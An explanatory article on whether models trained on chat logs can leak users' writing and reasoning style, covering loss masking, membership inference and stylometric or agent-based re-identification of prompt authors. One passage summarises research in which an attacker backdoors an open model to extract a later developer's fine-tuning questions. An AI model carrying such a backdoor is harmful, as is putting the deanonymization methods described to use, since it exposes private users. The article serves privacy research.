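# Can models trained on chat logs leak individual users' writing and reasoning style

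## How chat logs become training data, and what would count as a leak

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation between a person and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. Companies that build these models train newer versions partly on what people typed to older ones. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how, by the autumn of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all trained on at least some consumer chats unless the user opted out.

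Chat logs contain obvious secrets, such as diagnoses, debts and draft contracts. They also contain traces of each user's writing and reasoning style, which are harder to remove. Writing style is a person's habitual choice of words, punctuation, syntax and layout, whatever the subject. Reasoning style is their habitual way of working through a problem, such as what they check first and how they revise. The question is whether either style can pass from the logs into the trained model and then to a third party, meaning someone who can use the model but cannot see the logs. A third party might try to find out whether a particular user's chats were in the training data, or to make the model write or argue as that user does.

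### From a stored chat to a training example

Commercial pipelines are mostly closed, so the clearest example is a public dataset, WildChat, which contains roughly 652,000 real conversations. Its makers gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to keep their chat histories (*Packing Analysis*, 2024). Before releasing the conversations, they ran software over them to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses, according to Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag's *PersonaFactory* (2026). When Doan and colleagues ran one of the same tools over a sample of the released chats, it still flagged something in 12.2% of them. This kind of filter also targets only identifying facts, so it doesn't change a person's spelling, their run-on sentences or the order in which they ask things.

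Next, a developer chooses which conversations to use. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published their full training method in *Tulu 3* (2024). They took 100,000 of the 241,307 WildChat conversations with GPT-4 available to them, and removed empty messages, messages with certain keywords (such as "OpenAI") and examples that overlapped with the safety tests they planned to run. WildChat supplied about one in nine of the 939,344 prompts they used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of text.

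At this point the conversation is still a list of separate messages, but a model takes one continuous string. A chat template joins the messages and wraps each in markers that show who wrote it. The template in the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model fine-tuned on WildChat, puts the word "User" or "Assistant" before each message and a special end marker after it. A message that the person wrote is called a user turn, and a reply that the model wrote is called an assistant turn.

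### Tokens, likelihood and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss as the model's "surprise" at the token. A token given a probability of 1 has zero loss, and an unlikely token has a high loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the total loss.

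Suppose a person types "wat color is the sky" and the chatbot answers "It is blue." Treat each word and the full stop as one token, leave the role markers aside, and let the probabilities be these (they are invented for illustration):

| Token | Writer | Probability | Loss | Loss with user turn masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wat | person | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 |
| color | person | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
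| is | person | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 |
| the | person | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 |
| sky | person | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| It | chatbot | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| is | chatbot | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| blue | chatbot | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| . | chatbot | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The total is about 15.0, and the person's five words contribute 13.1 of it. Nearly half of the total comes from one misspelling. Training on every token would therefore push the model quite hard towards expecting users to open with "wat". Personal quirks are improbable almost by definition, so an unmasked loss is largest on them.

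### Loss masking

Most developers avoid this by loss masking, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, wrote the rule out. In slightly simplified notation it is

L = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token belongs to an assistant turn and 0 if it does not. In the example the loss drops from 15.0 to 1.9.

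*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes one recipe in which the model processes the whole sequence, but only the reply contributes to the loss. The software applies the template to everything up to the start of the reply and counts the tokens to find the split point. It then makes a list of labels, where each label is the token the model should predict at that position. Finally, it overwrites every label before the split point with −100, a value that the loss calculation skips.

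The masked words stay in the model's input, so they affect both its predictions for the reply and the resulting changes to its parameters (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026). In the example, "blue" is a good guess only because "sky" came earlier. Training on the reply teaches the model how to answer someone who types "wat", without teaching it to type "wat".

Published recipes mostly compute the training loss only on the assistant's turns. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model should learn to produce responses, not to predict user queries. For long conversations, it describes counting either every assistant turn or only the final one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes counting every assistant turn for a model that answers directly and only the final one for a model that reasons first. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning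 Model* (2026) also describes assistant-only loss.

Some training setups do train the model to predict users' messages, though. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a popular open-source training library, can restrict the loss to assistant turns, but this option is off by default. A developer who loads an ordinary conversational dataset and changes nothing will train on the user turns as well. (If the dataset is split into prompts and completions, the default is to score only the completions.) Some developers also use chat data in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* includes user, system and assistant tokens in the loss at that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) put data from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set into mid-training as plain text, with blank lines between messages and no template. That format has no role markers for a mask to follow,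 and mid-training ordinarily scores every token, so the model was presumably trained to predict users' own messages too.

OpenAI's privacy policy, as Mireshghallah and Li quote it, allows the company to use people's content "to train the models that power ChatGPT". But for the big commercial chatbots, outsiders can't check which tokens count towards the loss, how many times the model trains on each conversation, or how real chats are mixed with synthetic ones. Commercial developers probably mask user turns much as the open recipes do, but that is a guess.

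Masking the user's words makes them harder to extract from a model but does not guarantee that they stay private. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), an attacker plants a backdoor in an open model, waits for someone else to fine-tune it, and then tries to extract that developer's training questions. Extraction became infeasible when the developer masked the questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that masking had a weaker effect on a related poisoning attack, reducing near-verbatim recovery of the questions without removing the risk. Both studies used instruction and problem-solving datasets, which differ greatly from personal conversation, and in both the attacker had tampered with the training.

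### What the replies carry

Even if user turns are perfectly masked, a model can still learn from users' writing through the assistant turns. If someone pastes in a cover letter and asks the chatbot to fix the commas, the reply is almost entirely that person's prose, and every token of it counts towards the loss. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of summaries and of stories that the chatbot continues in the user's style.

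Doan and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, on several versions of the same 79,817 conversations, computing loss only on assistant turns. One version was the original. For another, a model rewrote the user turns in the voices of invented personas, each with its own habits of capitalization, punctuation and emoji, and then wrote new replies to suit. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 300 new requests, each written in the voices of 12 personas. The model trained on the persona version followed the user's formality more closely than the one trained on the originals (a correlation of 0.463 against 0.378) and mirrored emoji much more (0.392 against 0.125). The content of its answers was about as stable as the other model's.

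So a model can learn to adopt features of the current user's style even if user turns are never training targets. But the experiment did not test whether a model would reproduce the style of someone from the training data who is absent from the conversation, which a leak to a third party would require. The effect was also partly built into the training data, because the model that wrote the replies had a description of each persona.

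Preference training also captures something about the user. The developer shows the model pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains it to make the preferred reply more likely. The Tülu 3 team reused 100,000 WildChat prompts at this stage but generated the preference data synthetically. Companies that run a chatbot also have their users' reactions. Mireshghallah and Li note that at OpenAI, a thumbs up or down can send the whole conversation to training even if the user has opted out. Because the user didn't write the replies, the reaction records taste, such as a liking for blunt answers or a dislike of bullet points. One person's ratings must be a faint signal among everyone else's, but they still contain information about that person.

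### What counts as a leak

Suppose a developer trains one model on many users' chats, including Ana's, and then trains another from scratch in exactly the same way, on the same data minus her chats. A leak is anything a third party can learn about Ana, or do concerning her, with the first model but not with the second. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and two runs on identical data also differ a little, so the comparison is strictly between the models that training tends to produce with her chats and those it tends to produce without them.

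The definition gives some results that may look odd at first. If Ana is a newspaper columnist with hundreds of articles online, the models trained with and without her chats may both imitate her very well, and this is not a leak from her chats. If she ends her messages with a phrase she invented, and only the model trained with her chats can complete it, that is a leak, though a trivial one. If her brother told the chatbot about her divorce, removing Ana's chats leaves his in place, and both models may reveal the divorce. That counts as a leak from his chats, even though the information is about Ana. A definition based on whose logs were used will always handle such cases awkwardly.

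Retraining a commercial model once per user is impractical, so researchers use substitutes. A common one, which *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks* describes, compares the fine-tuned model's loss on a text with that of a reference model, typically the same model before fine-tuning. If the loss has fallen unusually far, the text was probably in the training data. But the reference model lacks everybody's chats, and the definition requires a model that lacks only Ana's. Suppose the probability of "wat" was 0.001 before fine-tuning and 0.004 after it, and a model trained without Ana's chats gives 0.0039 because thousands of other people type "wat" too. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on that token by 1.39, of which Ana's chats account for only about 0.03. Researchers who use this comparison can easily mistake evidence that a model has learned how users in general write for evidence about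 one user.

### Other ways chats get out

Chats can also be exposed without being used for training. Staff and courts may read the logs. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers will read some conversations, and in May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. Thieves or careless engineers may also expose the database. In January 2025, security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat history. Mireshghallah and Li collect these and several similar cases.

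A leak through a chatbot's memory feature is easy to mistake for a leak from training, because in both cases the information comes out through the model's replies. Memory stores details from earlier chats and places them in the model's input during later ones. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave models a secret number in their input, told them to keep it confidential, and used a separate decoder to try to read the digits from their replies. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder got about 70% of digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, and it did nearly as well when the instruction took the form of a memory file.

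The comparison with and without Ana's chats rules out all of these as leaks in the sense used here, because each could happen at a company that had never trained on conversations. The remedies also differ. Deleting a stored memory removes it from later conversations, but deleting a log does not change a model that has already trained on it.

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have their priorities wrong. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each addressed. Leakage of training data through the model accounted for 48.4% of the papers, direct exposure of chats for 43.6%, and everything else for 8%, including leaks through a model's context and the use of models to infer people's traits from their posts. They argue that verbatim memorization of pretraining text is rare and usually requires repeated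 copies of the text, whereas breaches, court orders and confusing consent screens now expose whole conversations.

By their own figures, a fair amount of research already covers direct exposure of chats. They reply that most of it develops cryptographic or decentralized systems, which do little for people whose chats are already on a company's servers. Counting papers can't show which harms are largest, and their only evidence on that point is a list of incidents. They are probably right that someone who wants Ana's conversations would do better to attack the database than the model. But they make an explicit exception for fine-tuning, which is usually the stage when models are trained on user chats. Memorization is more likely at that stage because the datasets are smaller, the model trains on them more times, and they come last in training.

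A third party who has only the model can still ask three things about a person: whether their chats were in the training data, what text of theirs the model repeats, and whether it can imitate them in text they never wrote. The answers could differ for the same model.

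## Whether people can be recognised from their prompts

A model can leak a user's style only if that user's messages have a recognisable style, and it isn't obvious that chat messages do. Researchers have mostly tested author recognition on blog posts, news articles and reviews, whereas a request to a chatbot is often a sentence or two typed in a hurry.

### Idiolect, attribution and verification

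Linguists call one person's own way of using a language an idiolect. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering syntax and the organisation of a text as well as word choice. The paper also reports that linguists disagree about where idiolects come from. Some hold that each is only a particular mixture of group habits, while others hold that individual languages come first and group habits emerge from them. People can be recognised on either view, because thousands may type "wat", as Ana does, but far fewer will share all of her habits.

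Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, has two standard tasks. Authorship attribution means picking the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates, and authorship verification means deciding whether one given person wrote it. Attribution is much easier in a closed set, where the true author is certain to be among the candidates, because the software only has to pick the best match, even if it is a poor one. In an open set, the author may be someone else, so the software must also decide when to reject every candidate.

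Suppose Ana types "hey can u fix this, my script keeps crashing when i load 2 files??" and Ben types "Please review this script. It crashes whenever I load two files." (Both messages are invented.) Software can turn each of them into a few numbers:

| Feature | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in characters | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 14 | 5.5 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
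| Stopwords as a share of all words | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Punctuation as a share of all characters | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Capitals as a share of all characters | 0 | 0.047 |
| Digits as a share of all characters | 0.015 | 0 |

Stopwords are very common words such as "this" and "my". *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) measured ten features on real prompts, these seven plus the shares of nouns, verbs and adjectives. For news articles, *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) added others, including a readability score, the share of words that occur only once, and a language model's summary of the writing style. A single prompt is too short for some of these features. For example, neither Ana nor Ben repeats a word, so the third row doesn't distinguish them.

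Software can also count words and pairs of neighboring words, giving more weight to those that few other messages contain. It would then pick up Ana's "can u" and Ben's "please review", but also "script", "load" and "files", which reveal the subject but little about either person's style. Another method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ana's and Ben's embeddings should be close together because both want the same thing.

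### Picking one user out of a thousand

Patel and colleagues tried all three kinds of description on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They kept only the first message of each conversation because they thought people start to copy the chatbot's vocabulary once it has replied. That effect may be small, at least between people, since Yadav and colleagues found no meaningful drift in mailing-list emails towards the style of the person being answered. The final dataset had 20,680 English prompts, 20 from each of 1,034 users, with a median length of 98 characters. Patel and colleagues trained the software on 16 prompts from each user, then tested whether it could name the writer of prompts it had not seen.

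| What the software compared | Correct at the first guess |
|---|---|
| Word counts and embeddings combined | 64.2% |
| Word counts | 63.0% |
| Sequences of two to five characters | 54.2% |
| Embeddings | 52.4% |
| Ten style features | 24.9% |
| Nothing (random guess) | 0.1% |

These figures are high for such short texts, but they come from a closed set of about a thousand people. With word counts, accuracy fell from 76.9% among 100 users to 62.3% among 1,034. If it kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in users, it would be about 19% among a million users and would reach zero well before a hundred million. The large chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, though this is a crude extrapolation from a narrow range.

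The results were also much worse when the writer might not be on the list. Patel and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software wrongly rejects genuine users as often as it wrongly accepts strangers. The best method's rate was 38.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the threshold was strict enough to accept only 1% of strangers, the same method recognized 16.6% of genuine users.

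It is also uncertain whether each "user" is one person. WildChat doesn't record names. It replaces each internet (IP) address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same whenever the address reappears, and Patel and colleagues counted each hash as one person. But a household or office may share an address, and one person's address may change. The researchers argue that such errors can only make identification harder, so their figures are a lower bound.

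The 64.2% figure is probably too high for ordinary people, because some addresses belong to automated scripts, which repeatedly send near-identical prompts and are trivial to identify. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, used a larger release of WildChat and manually checked conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters. Most came from bots, so they removed them. Patel and colleagues list four filters, none of which deals with repeated prompts, and they favored the addresses that had sent the most. They also describe no time gap between training and test prompts, so if someone made two requests about the same essay on the same afternoon, one could be in the training set and the other in the test set.

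### Distinctive as a group, inconsistent from prompt to prompt

In Patel and colleagues' main comparison of six systems, the one using only the ten style features showed the widest gap between the scores of genuine users and those of strangers, but it made the fewest correct identifications. They describe this as a paradox and conclude that users differ clearly in style, but that no single prompt represents its author reliably because style shifts with the task.

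This inconsistency is plausible. Ana's next request might be "write a formal letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", which has no question marks and an average word length of 4.5, much closer to Ben's 4.7 than to her earlier 3.6. The missing capital is almost the only feature of her earlier style that remains. More sample prompts would help a little. In a separate test with a simpler classifier, the style features identified the right user out of 1,034 in 10.0% of cases with five sample prompts per person and 17.7% with twenty.

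Some of this inconsistency may follow a pattern. Yadav and colleagues modeled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, novels, emails and Wikipedia text, and let the number of styles vary from one writer to the next. A single style best described 21% of the writers, while 61% had two to four styles and 18% had five or more. Software that averages all of a person's writing into one profile blurs these styles together. Redditors who posted in only a few communities were highly recognizable, and recognition fell quickly as the number of communities rose. Someone who asks a chatbot about code, a landlord and dinner resembles a Redditor who posts in many communities. But every text in the study had at least 100 words, several times the length of a typical prompt, so we can't tell from it how many styles a person has when talking to a chatbot.

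The evidence that users are distinctive is weaker than it looks. It rests on a d′ of 0.95, but d′ divides the difference between two average scores by their spread and ignores which average is higher. Here, strangers scored higher on average than genuine users. A genuine user's score is the similarity between a new prompt and that user's own profile, while a stranger's score is the similarity between the stranger's prompt and the closest of about 800 profiles. With only ten numbers per prompt, almost any prompt lies close to somebody's profile, so strangers can easily outscore genuine users. A randomly chosen genuine prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen stranger's prompt only 27.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that the scores carried no information.

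The accuracy figure is better evidence. Predictions based on ten crude features identified the right user about 250 times as often as guessing would, so the features carry some information about who wrote a prompt, but far too little to identify most people.

### Linking anonymous conversations

Several services now offer anonymous access to commercial chatbots. They forward a customer's prompts without the account details or IP address, but the chatbot provider still sees the text. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could identify the people behind such conversations using older conversations from known users. Their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, uses about 172,500 WildChat conversations and nearly 4,000 conversations between programmers and coding agents (chatbots that write and run code). They identified the programmers by GitHub username, which is much more reliable than an IP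 address. They identified WildChat users by combining the hashed IP address with the language settings and self-description that a web browser sends.

The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each dataset as anonymous and the rest as known history. In the main attack, they computed an embedding of each anonymous conversation, found the known conversation closest to it and guessed that both had the same author, unless the match was too weak. An attack on a person succeeded if it correctly linked at least one of their conversations. The researchers counted mistakes the same way, so a 10% false acceptance rate means that one in ten people with no history in the data had at least one conversation wrongly attributed to a known user.

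At that rate, the attacks re-identified 50–75% of the coding-agent users who had a history, against at most 5% for random guessing. There were only about 30 of these users, so each accounts for roughly three percentage points. In WildChat, which had between 500 and 1,500 such users depending on the test, the attacks re-identified up to about 10%, against at most 1% for guessing.

The WildChat figure would be of little use to a provider that wanted to name people. If anonymous prompts arrived from 1,000 people it knew and 1,000 it didn't, at these rates it would correctly name about 100 of the people it knew and attach a wrong name to about 100 strangers, with no way to tell which names were right. With the programmers, correct names would far outnumber wrongly named strangers. The attacks also weakened as the known conversations got older, and adding more history did not always help, because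 it added more candidates to confuse.

Pham and colleagues then tried to protect the users by altering the anonymous conversations:

- StyleRemix rewrote every message in a formal register and the active voice.
- A scrubber from the anonymity service OpenAnonymity replaced names, employers, places and projects with placeholders, and removed emoji, catchphrases and odd capitalization.
- DP-MLM replaced each word with one drawn at random from a language model's suggestions, under a formal privacy guarantee.
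- The researchers' own method, PromptEmbad, left the messages alone and added one more, written to make the embedding software treat the conversation as being about something else.

None of them made much difference to how many people the attack could re-identify. DP-MLM damaged the text most, with a language model judge rating 53.4% of the resulting coding conversations unusable, but the attack still re-identified roughly 40–50% of the programmers. PromptEmbad worked best against a different attack, in which the attacker has no known users and groups anonymous conversations by author, but it barely reduced the number of people re-identified by the first attack.

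### Style or topic

In *PromptPrint*, correct identifications fell from 64.2% to 42.9% when a neural model paraphrased the test prompts. By contrast, rewriting had little effect on the attack in *PromptAnonBench*.

How each team counted partly explains this. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of linking any one conversation to its author, and a rewriting tool cuts this by a third, to about 7%. Someone with 20 independent conversations would still have a 77% chance of at least one being linked, down from 88%. The tool therefore looks more effective when one counts prompts than when one counts people. Pham and colleagues also point out that a defense has to succeed on all of a person's conversations.

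The attacks also rely on different features of the text. *PromptPrint* relies partly on word counts, which change when a prompt is reworded. PromptAnonBench's main attack uses embeddings, which respond mostly to meaning, and a good paraphrase preserves meaning. This attack also uses everything the person typed in a conversation, not just the opening request.

If that explanation is right, much of what the software recognizes is topic. People return to the same projects, courses and problems, so a conversation about an unusual database bug probably comes from whoever asked about the same bug last month. Patel and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that users are identifiable by the wording of their prompts and not by the meaning, because word counts beat embeddings in their tests. But that result doesn't settle the matter, because a word like "boiler" reflects both the user's choice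 of words and the topic. The signal also survives paraphrase, at 42.9% or more than 400 times chance, although they write that it vanishes entirely.

Another of their tests points towards topic. They replaced up to 30% of adjectives and adverbs with synonyms and left the nouns and verbs as they were. Accuracy stayed at 64.1%. The words they left alone are mostly the ones that say what a prompt is about. Pham and colleagues' results fit too, because StyleRemix and the scrubber changed people's style and the attack still worked. PromptEmbad fits less well, since disguising the topic should have protected people and mostly didn't. (The original conversation was still there in full, though, so the disguise may have been thin.)

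Zhang and Zhang, by contrast, studied news articles. They gave software a journalist's earlier articles and had it decide whether that journalist had written a new one. Comparing embeddings gave an F1 score of 0.50 with either 10 or 500 earlier articles. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false matches. Giving a language model measurements of writing style raised the score to 0.83 with 500 articles. Journalists cover many subjects, often the same ones as their colleagues, so embeddings are little help in identifying who wrote an article, and style is more useful.

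The signal there was style, so rewriting the articles could remove most of it. Ordinary paraphrase lowered the score only to 0.76, but the score fell to 0.56, close to chance, when the software listed the features that had identified the author and a language model rewrote the article to change them. This approach is harder to use on prompts because their content can also identify the user, and a programmer who disguises their punctuation habits still has to describe the bug they need fixed.

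Style still contributes to the signal. Yadav and colleagues tested their models on Reddit communities held out of training, where an author's usual topics are less help. Accuracy fell but remained well above chance. A similar test on prompts would compare the same person on new subjects with different people on the same subject, but neither Patel and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues ran one. Without it, the best reading is that topic and its vocabulary account for most of the link between a person's prompts, and style adds a smaller amount that varies from person to person.

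### Finding the person behind the text

Linking two anonymous prompts to each other doesn't reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, relying more on what they say than how they say it. In their system, a language model first summarizes what an account's posts reveal about its owner, such as job, city and interests. Embeddings then narrow a large pool of candidates to a shortlist, stronger models compare those that remain, and the system makes a guess only if its confidence is high enough.

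For one test, Lermen and colleagues found 987 people on LinkedIn whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had their system search for the matching accounts among about 89,000. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%. As they acknowledge, people who link to their own LinkedIn profile are probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden, so the system would find a smaller share of the second group.

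Their test closest to chat logs used transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work. An agent with web access correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research and misidentified 2 others. The researchers judged the matches by hand, so these numbers are somewhat uncertain. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent identified a person from the content of ChatGPT logs, not the writing style, even though names, email addresses and file paths were masked. The agent started with a broad set of candidates based on hints about location and employer. The person's role and research topic narrowed the set to one group, mentions of publications narrowed it to a few people, and dates in the chats, checked against public career histories, singled out one of them.

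Style matters more when the aim is to sound like someone. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) gave a language model the past tweets of 250 Twitter users and had it paraphrase a new tweet for each one. Two other models then judged whether this paraphrase or a human-written version suited the user better, and on average chose the paraphrase 49.7% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the past tweets to remove slang, cultural references and personal details, that figure fell to 13.0%. They conclude that the features that make a text sound like its author also identify the author.

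That may well be true, but the researchers never tried to identify anyone. They measured privacy by checking the tweets for risky features, giving informal language the greatest weight. Informal language appeared in 98.8% of the users' tweets before the rewriting, and a trait that nearly everyone has can't single anyone out, although particular slang might. The rewriting also removed style and personal content together, so the fall to 13.0% doesn't show which of them had carried the user's voice.

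### From the text to a trained model

All of these attacks start with the text whose author is to be identified, and the two studies of prompts also had earlier prompts sorted by user. A chatbot company has such a collection, but a third party does not. The experiments show that many people's prompts contain enough information to tell them apart, which is a precondition for leaking their style. They do not show that a model trained on those prompts retains any of that information.

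In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, candidate list or writing samples, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training about the author's style and usual subjects. It named the right username for 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended, and for 69% among people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the text of these reviews nor their authorship had ever been public.

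Training on enough of a person's writing can let outsiders recognize new text by that person. But that training data was public writing, with a name or username attached to each piece and often hundreds of pieces per person. Chat logs can be used in training without the user's name, and loss masking usually excludes the user's own words. Desai and colleagues had no version of the model trained without a particular Redditor's posts, so they inferred the effect of exposure from how familiar a model reported being with each author. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but below 2% for authors it reported not knowing at all. Most people who write only to a chatbot would be in the second group.

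## What reasoning style is, and whether it can be measured

Reasoning style is a person's habitual way of working through a problem. It ought to survive paraphrasing, which changes the wording that software relies on to recognize people from their prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *InMind* that people often reach similar conclusions by different routes, and call this an individualized reasoning style.

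### Two people debugging one program

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot about the same script, which crashes when it loads two files. Ana guesses and tests. She suspects the second file is damaged, replaces it and reports that the script still crashes. Then she suspects the files are too big, cuts them in half and reports the same thing. Her fifth guess, that the script never closes the first file, is right. Ben reads the code from the top. He asks what line 1 does, then line 2, and changes nothing before he reaches line 9, where he asks why the script opens a second file without closing the first.

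If a model rewrites every message in the same plain English, Ana's "u" and double question marks disappear, and so does Ben's "please". Ana still makes a series of guesses, testing and dropping each one before making the next. Ben still asks questions that follow the order of the code, then makes one change at the end. Paraphrasing each message preserves this reasoning because it is in the order of the messages. A summary of the whole conversation, such as "the user fixed a script that left a file open", would fit both of them.

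Topic, expertise and opinions also survive a paraphrase and are easy to mistake for reasoning style. Ana and Ben ask about the same script, so topic can't distinguish them here, but in real logs their topics would differ. Expertise is harder to rule out. Ben may read from the top because he knows the programming language, while Ana guesses because she doesn't understand the code well. If she starts reading line by line once she has learned the language, her guessing came from a lack of knowledge rather than her reasoning style. An opinion is something a person would assert, which may not match how they reason. Ben may believe guessing is sloppy and still guess when he is tired.

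A habit counts as reasoning style only if it persists when the wording, the subject and the person's knowledge change. Most available measurements fall short of this demanding standard.

### What a chat log records

Most of this doesn't appear in finished prose. If Ana and Ben each wrote up the bug for a colleague, both might write that the script left a file open. Their chat logs show Ana's four wrong guesses, Ben's follow-up questions, and any point where either of them corrected the chatbot or changed their mind.

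But someone who pastes in a problem and accepts the first answer leaves almost no reasoning in the log. Some of the reasoning that does appear comes from the chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the period its data covers. If Ana checks the file sizes because the chatbot suggested it, that step reflects the chatbot's habit rather than hers.

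Reasoning style could identify people from their logs only if it were largely stable over time and across problems, distinctive enough that few people share it, and detectable from the text alone. The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from psychology experiments and games, and it is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

### Whether reasoning habits are stable

Psychologists have studied cognitive style, a close relative of reasoning style. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* defines it as the stable attitudes, preferences or habitual strategies that determine how someone perceives, remembers, learns and solves problems. A true cognitive style should also be unrelated to ability and personality. The best-known version distinguishes people who take things in as a whole from people who take them in part by part.

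Different tests of that division give inconsistent results. The same paper found that six instruments meant to measure it measured independent things. *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* compared Czech and Taiwanese students on two tasks, one with large figures built from smaller ones and the other with photographs of complex scenes, and found no significant relationship between students' results on the two. Cuneo, Antonietti and Mohr (2018), in *Unkept promises of cognitive styles*, found that personality largely predicted scores on a style questionnaire. Scores on a performance test, in which people search for a simple shape inside a complicated one, were instead related to general intelligence and uncorrelated with the questionnaire scores.

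These tasks are closer to perception than to debugging, and researchers have had more success with reasoning itself. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* describes a test in which participants learn a rule about an imaginary planet, such as "if the zorb sings, the rain turns red" (an invented example). They then learn that the rain is red and must decide whether it follows that the zorb sang. It doesn't, because something else might have turned the rain red. They also see 1,000 past observations. In five of the ten problems, the zorb sang in about 90% of the cases where the rain was red, and in the other five it sang in about 50%.

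Statistical reasoners accept the conclusion more often at 90% than at 50%. Counterexample reasoners reject it every time, because red rain sometimes falls without singing. According to *Interpretation of ambiguous trials along with reasoning strategy*, 65–75% of participants typically fit one of these types. Some of the rest switch between the two strategies, so not everyone has one fixed way of reasoning.

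Habits seem to persist when people repeat a task. In *Attention and learning strategies reveal distinct dimensions of psychiatric diseases*, participants completed one learning task twice, and those in four of the strategy groups were more likely than chance to stay in the same group. Researchers have rarely checked this elsewhere. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reviews tests of biases in judgment, such as ignoring base rates. Scores on these tests usually have good internal consistency, meaning that people's answers within one test correlate, but only two of the reviewed studies gave people the same test on separate occasions.

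Reasoning ability is a useful comparison for reasoning style. *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* reports that 4,523 volunteers took the same short verbal and numerical reasoning test twice, years apart. The agreement between their scores was 0.65, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same score. If Ana's reasoning habits were about that steady, they would be some help in recognizing her but would not be reliable on their own.

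*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) tests more directly whether reasoning habits carry over to new tasks. Digital twins are models meant to answer as a given person would. The study used 100 people who had answered hundreds of survey questions. From each person's answers, a language model wrote one profile of their background, one of how they make decisions (including their error patterns on reasoning tests and how much they like certainty), and one of what they value. Two small recent models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, then used the profiles to predict that person's answers to 120 items the models hadn't seen. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each addition gained over the background profile alone.

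| Added to the background profile | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Decision profile | +0.34 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Values profile | +1.19 | +1.46 |
| Both | +1.78 | +1.29 |

Information about people's values improved predictions a little, mostly predictions of what they would pay for things. The decision profile, which described how they reasoned, made no detectable difference overall, although two-thirds of the items came from experiments on cognitive biases, where it should matter most. On those items alone, it improved nano's predictions by 0.59 points and did not improve mini's.

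This is weaker evidence against stable reasoning habits than it looks. A survey records people's answers but not the reasoning behind them, so the decision profiles may have missed the habits that matter. Each person also saw only one version of each experiment, which makes individual susceptibility hard to detect. To tell whether the wording of a choice sways someone, a researcher would want to show them both versions.

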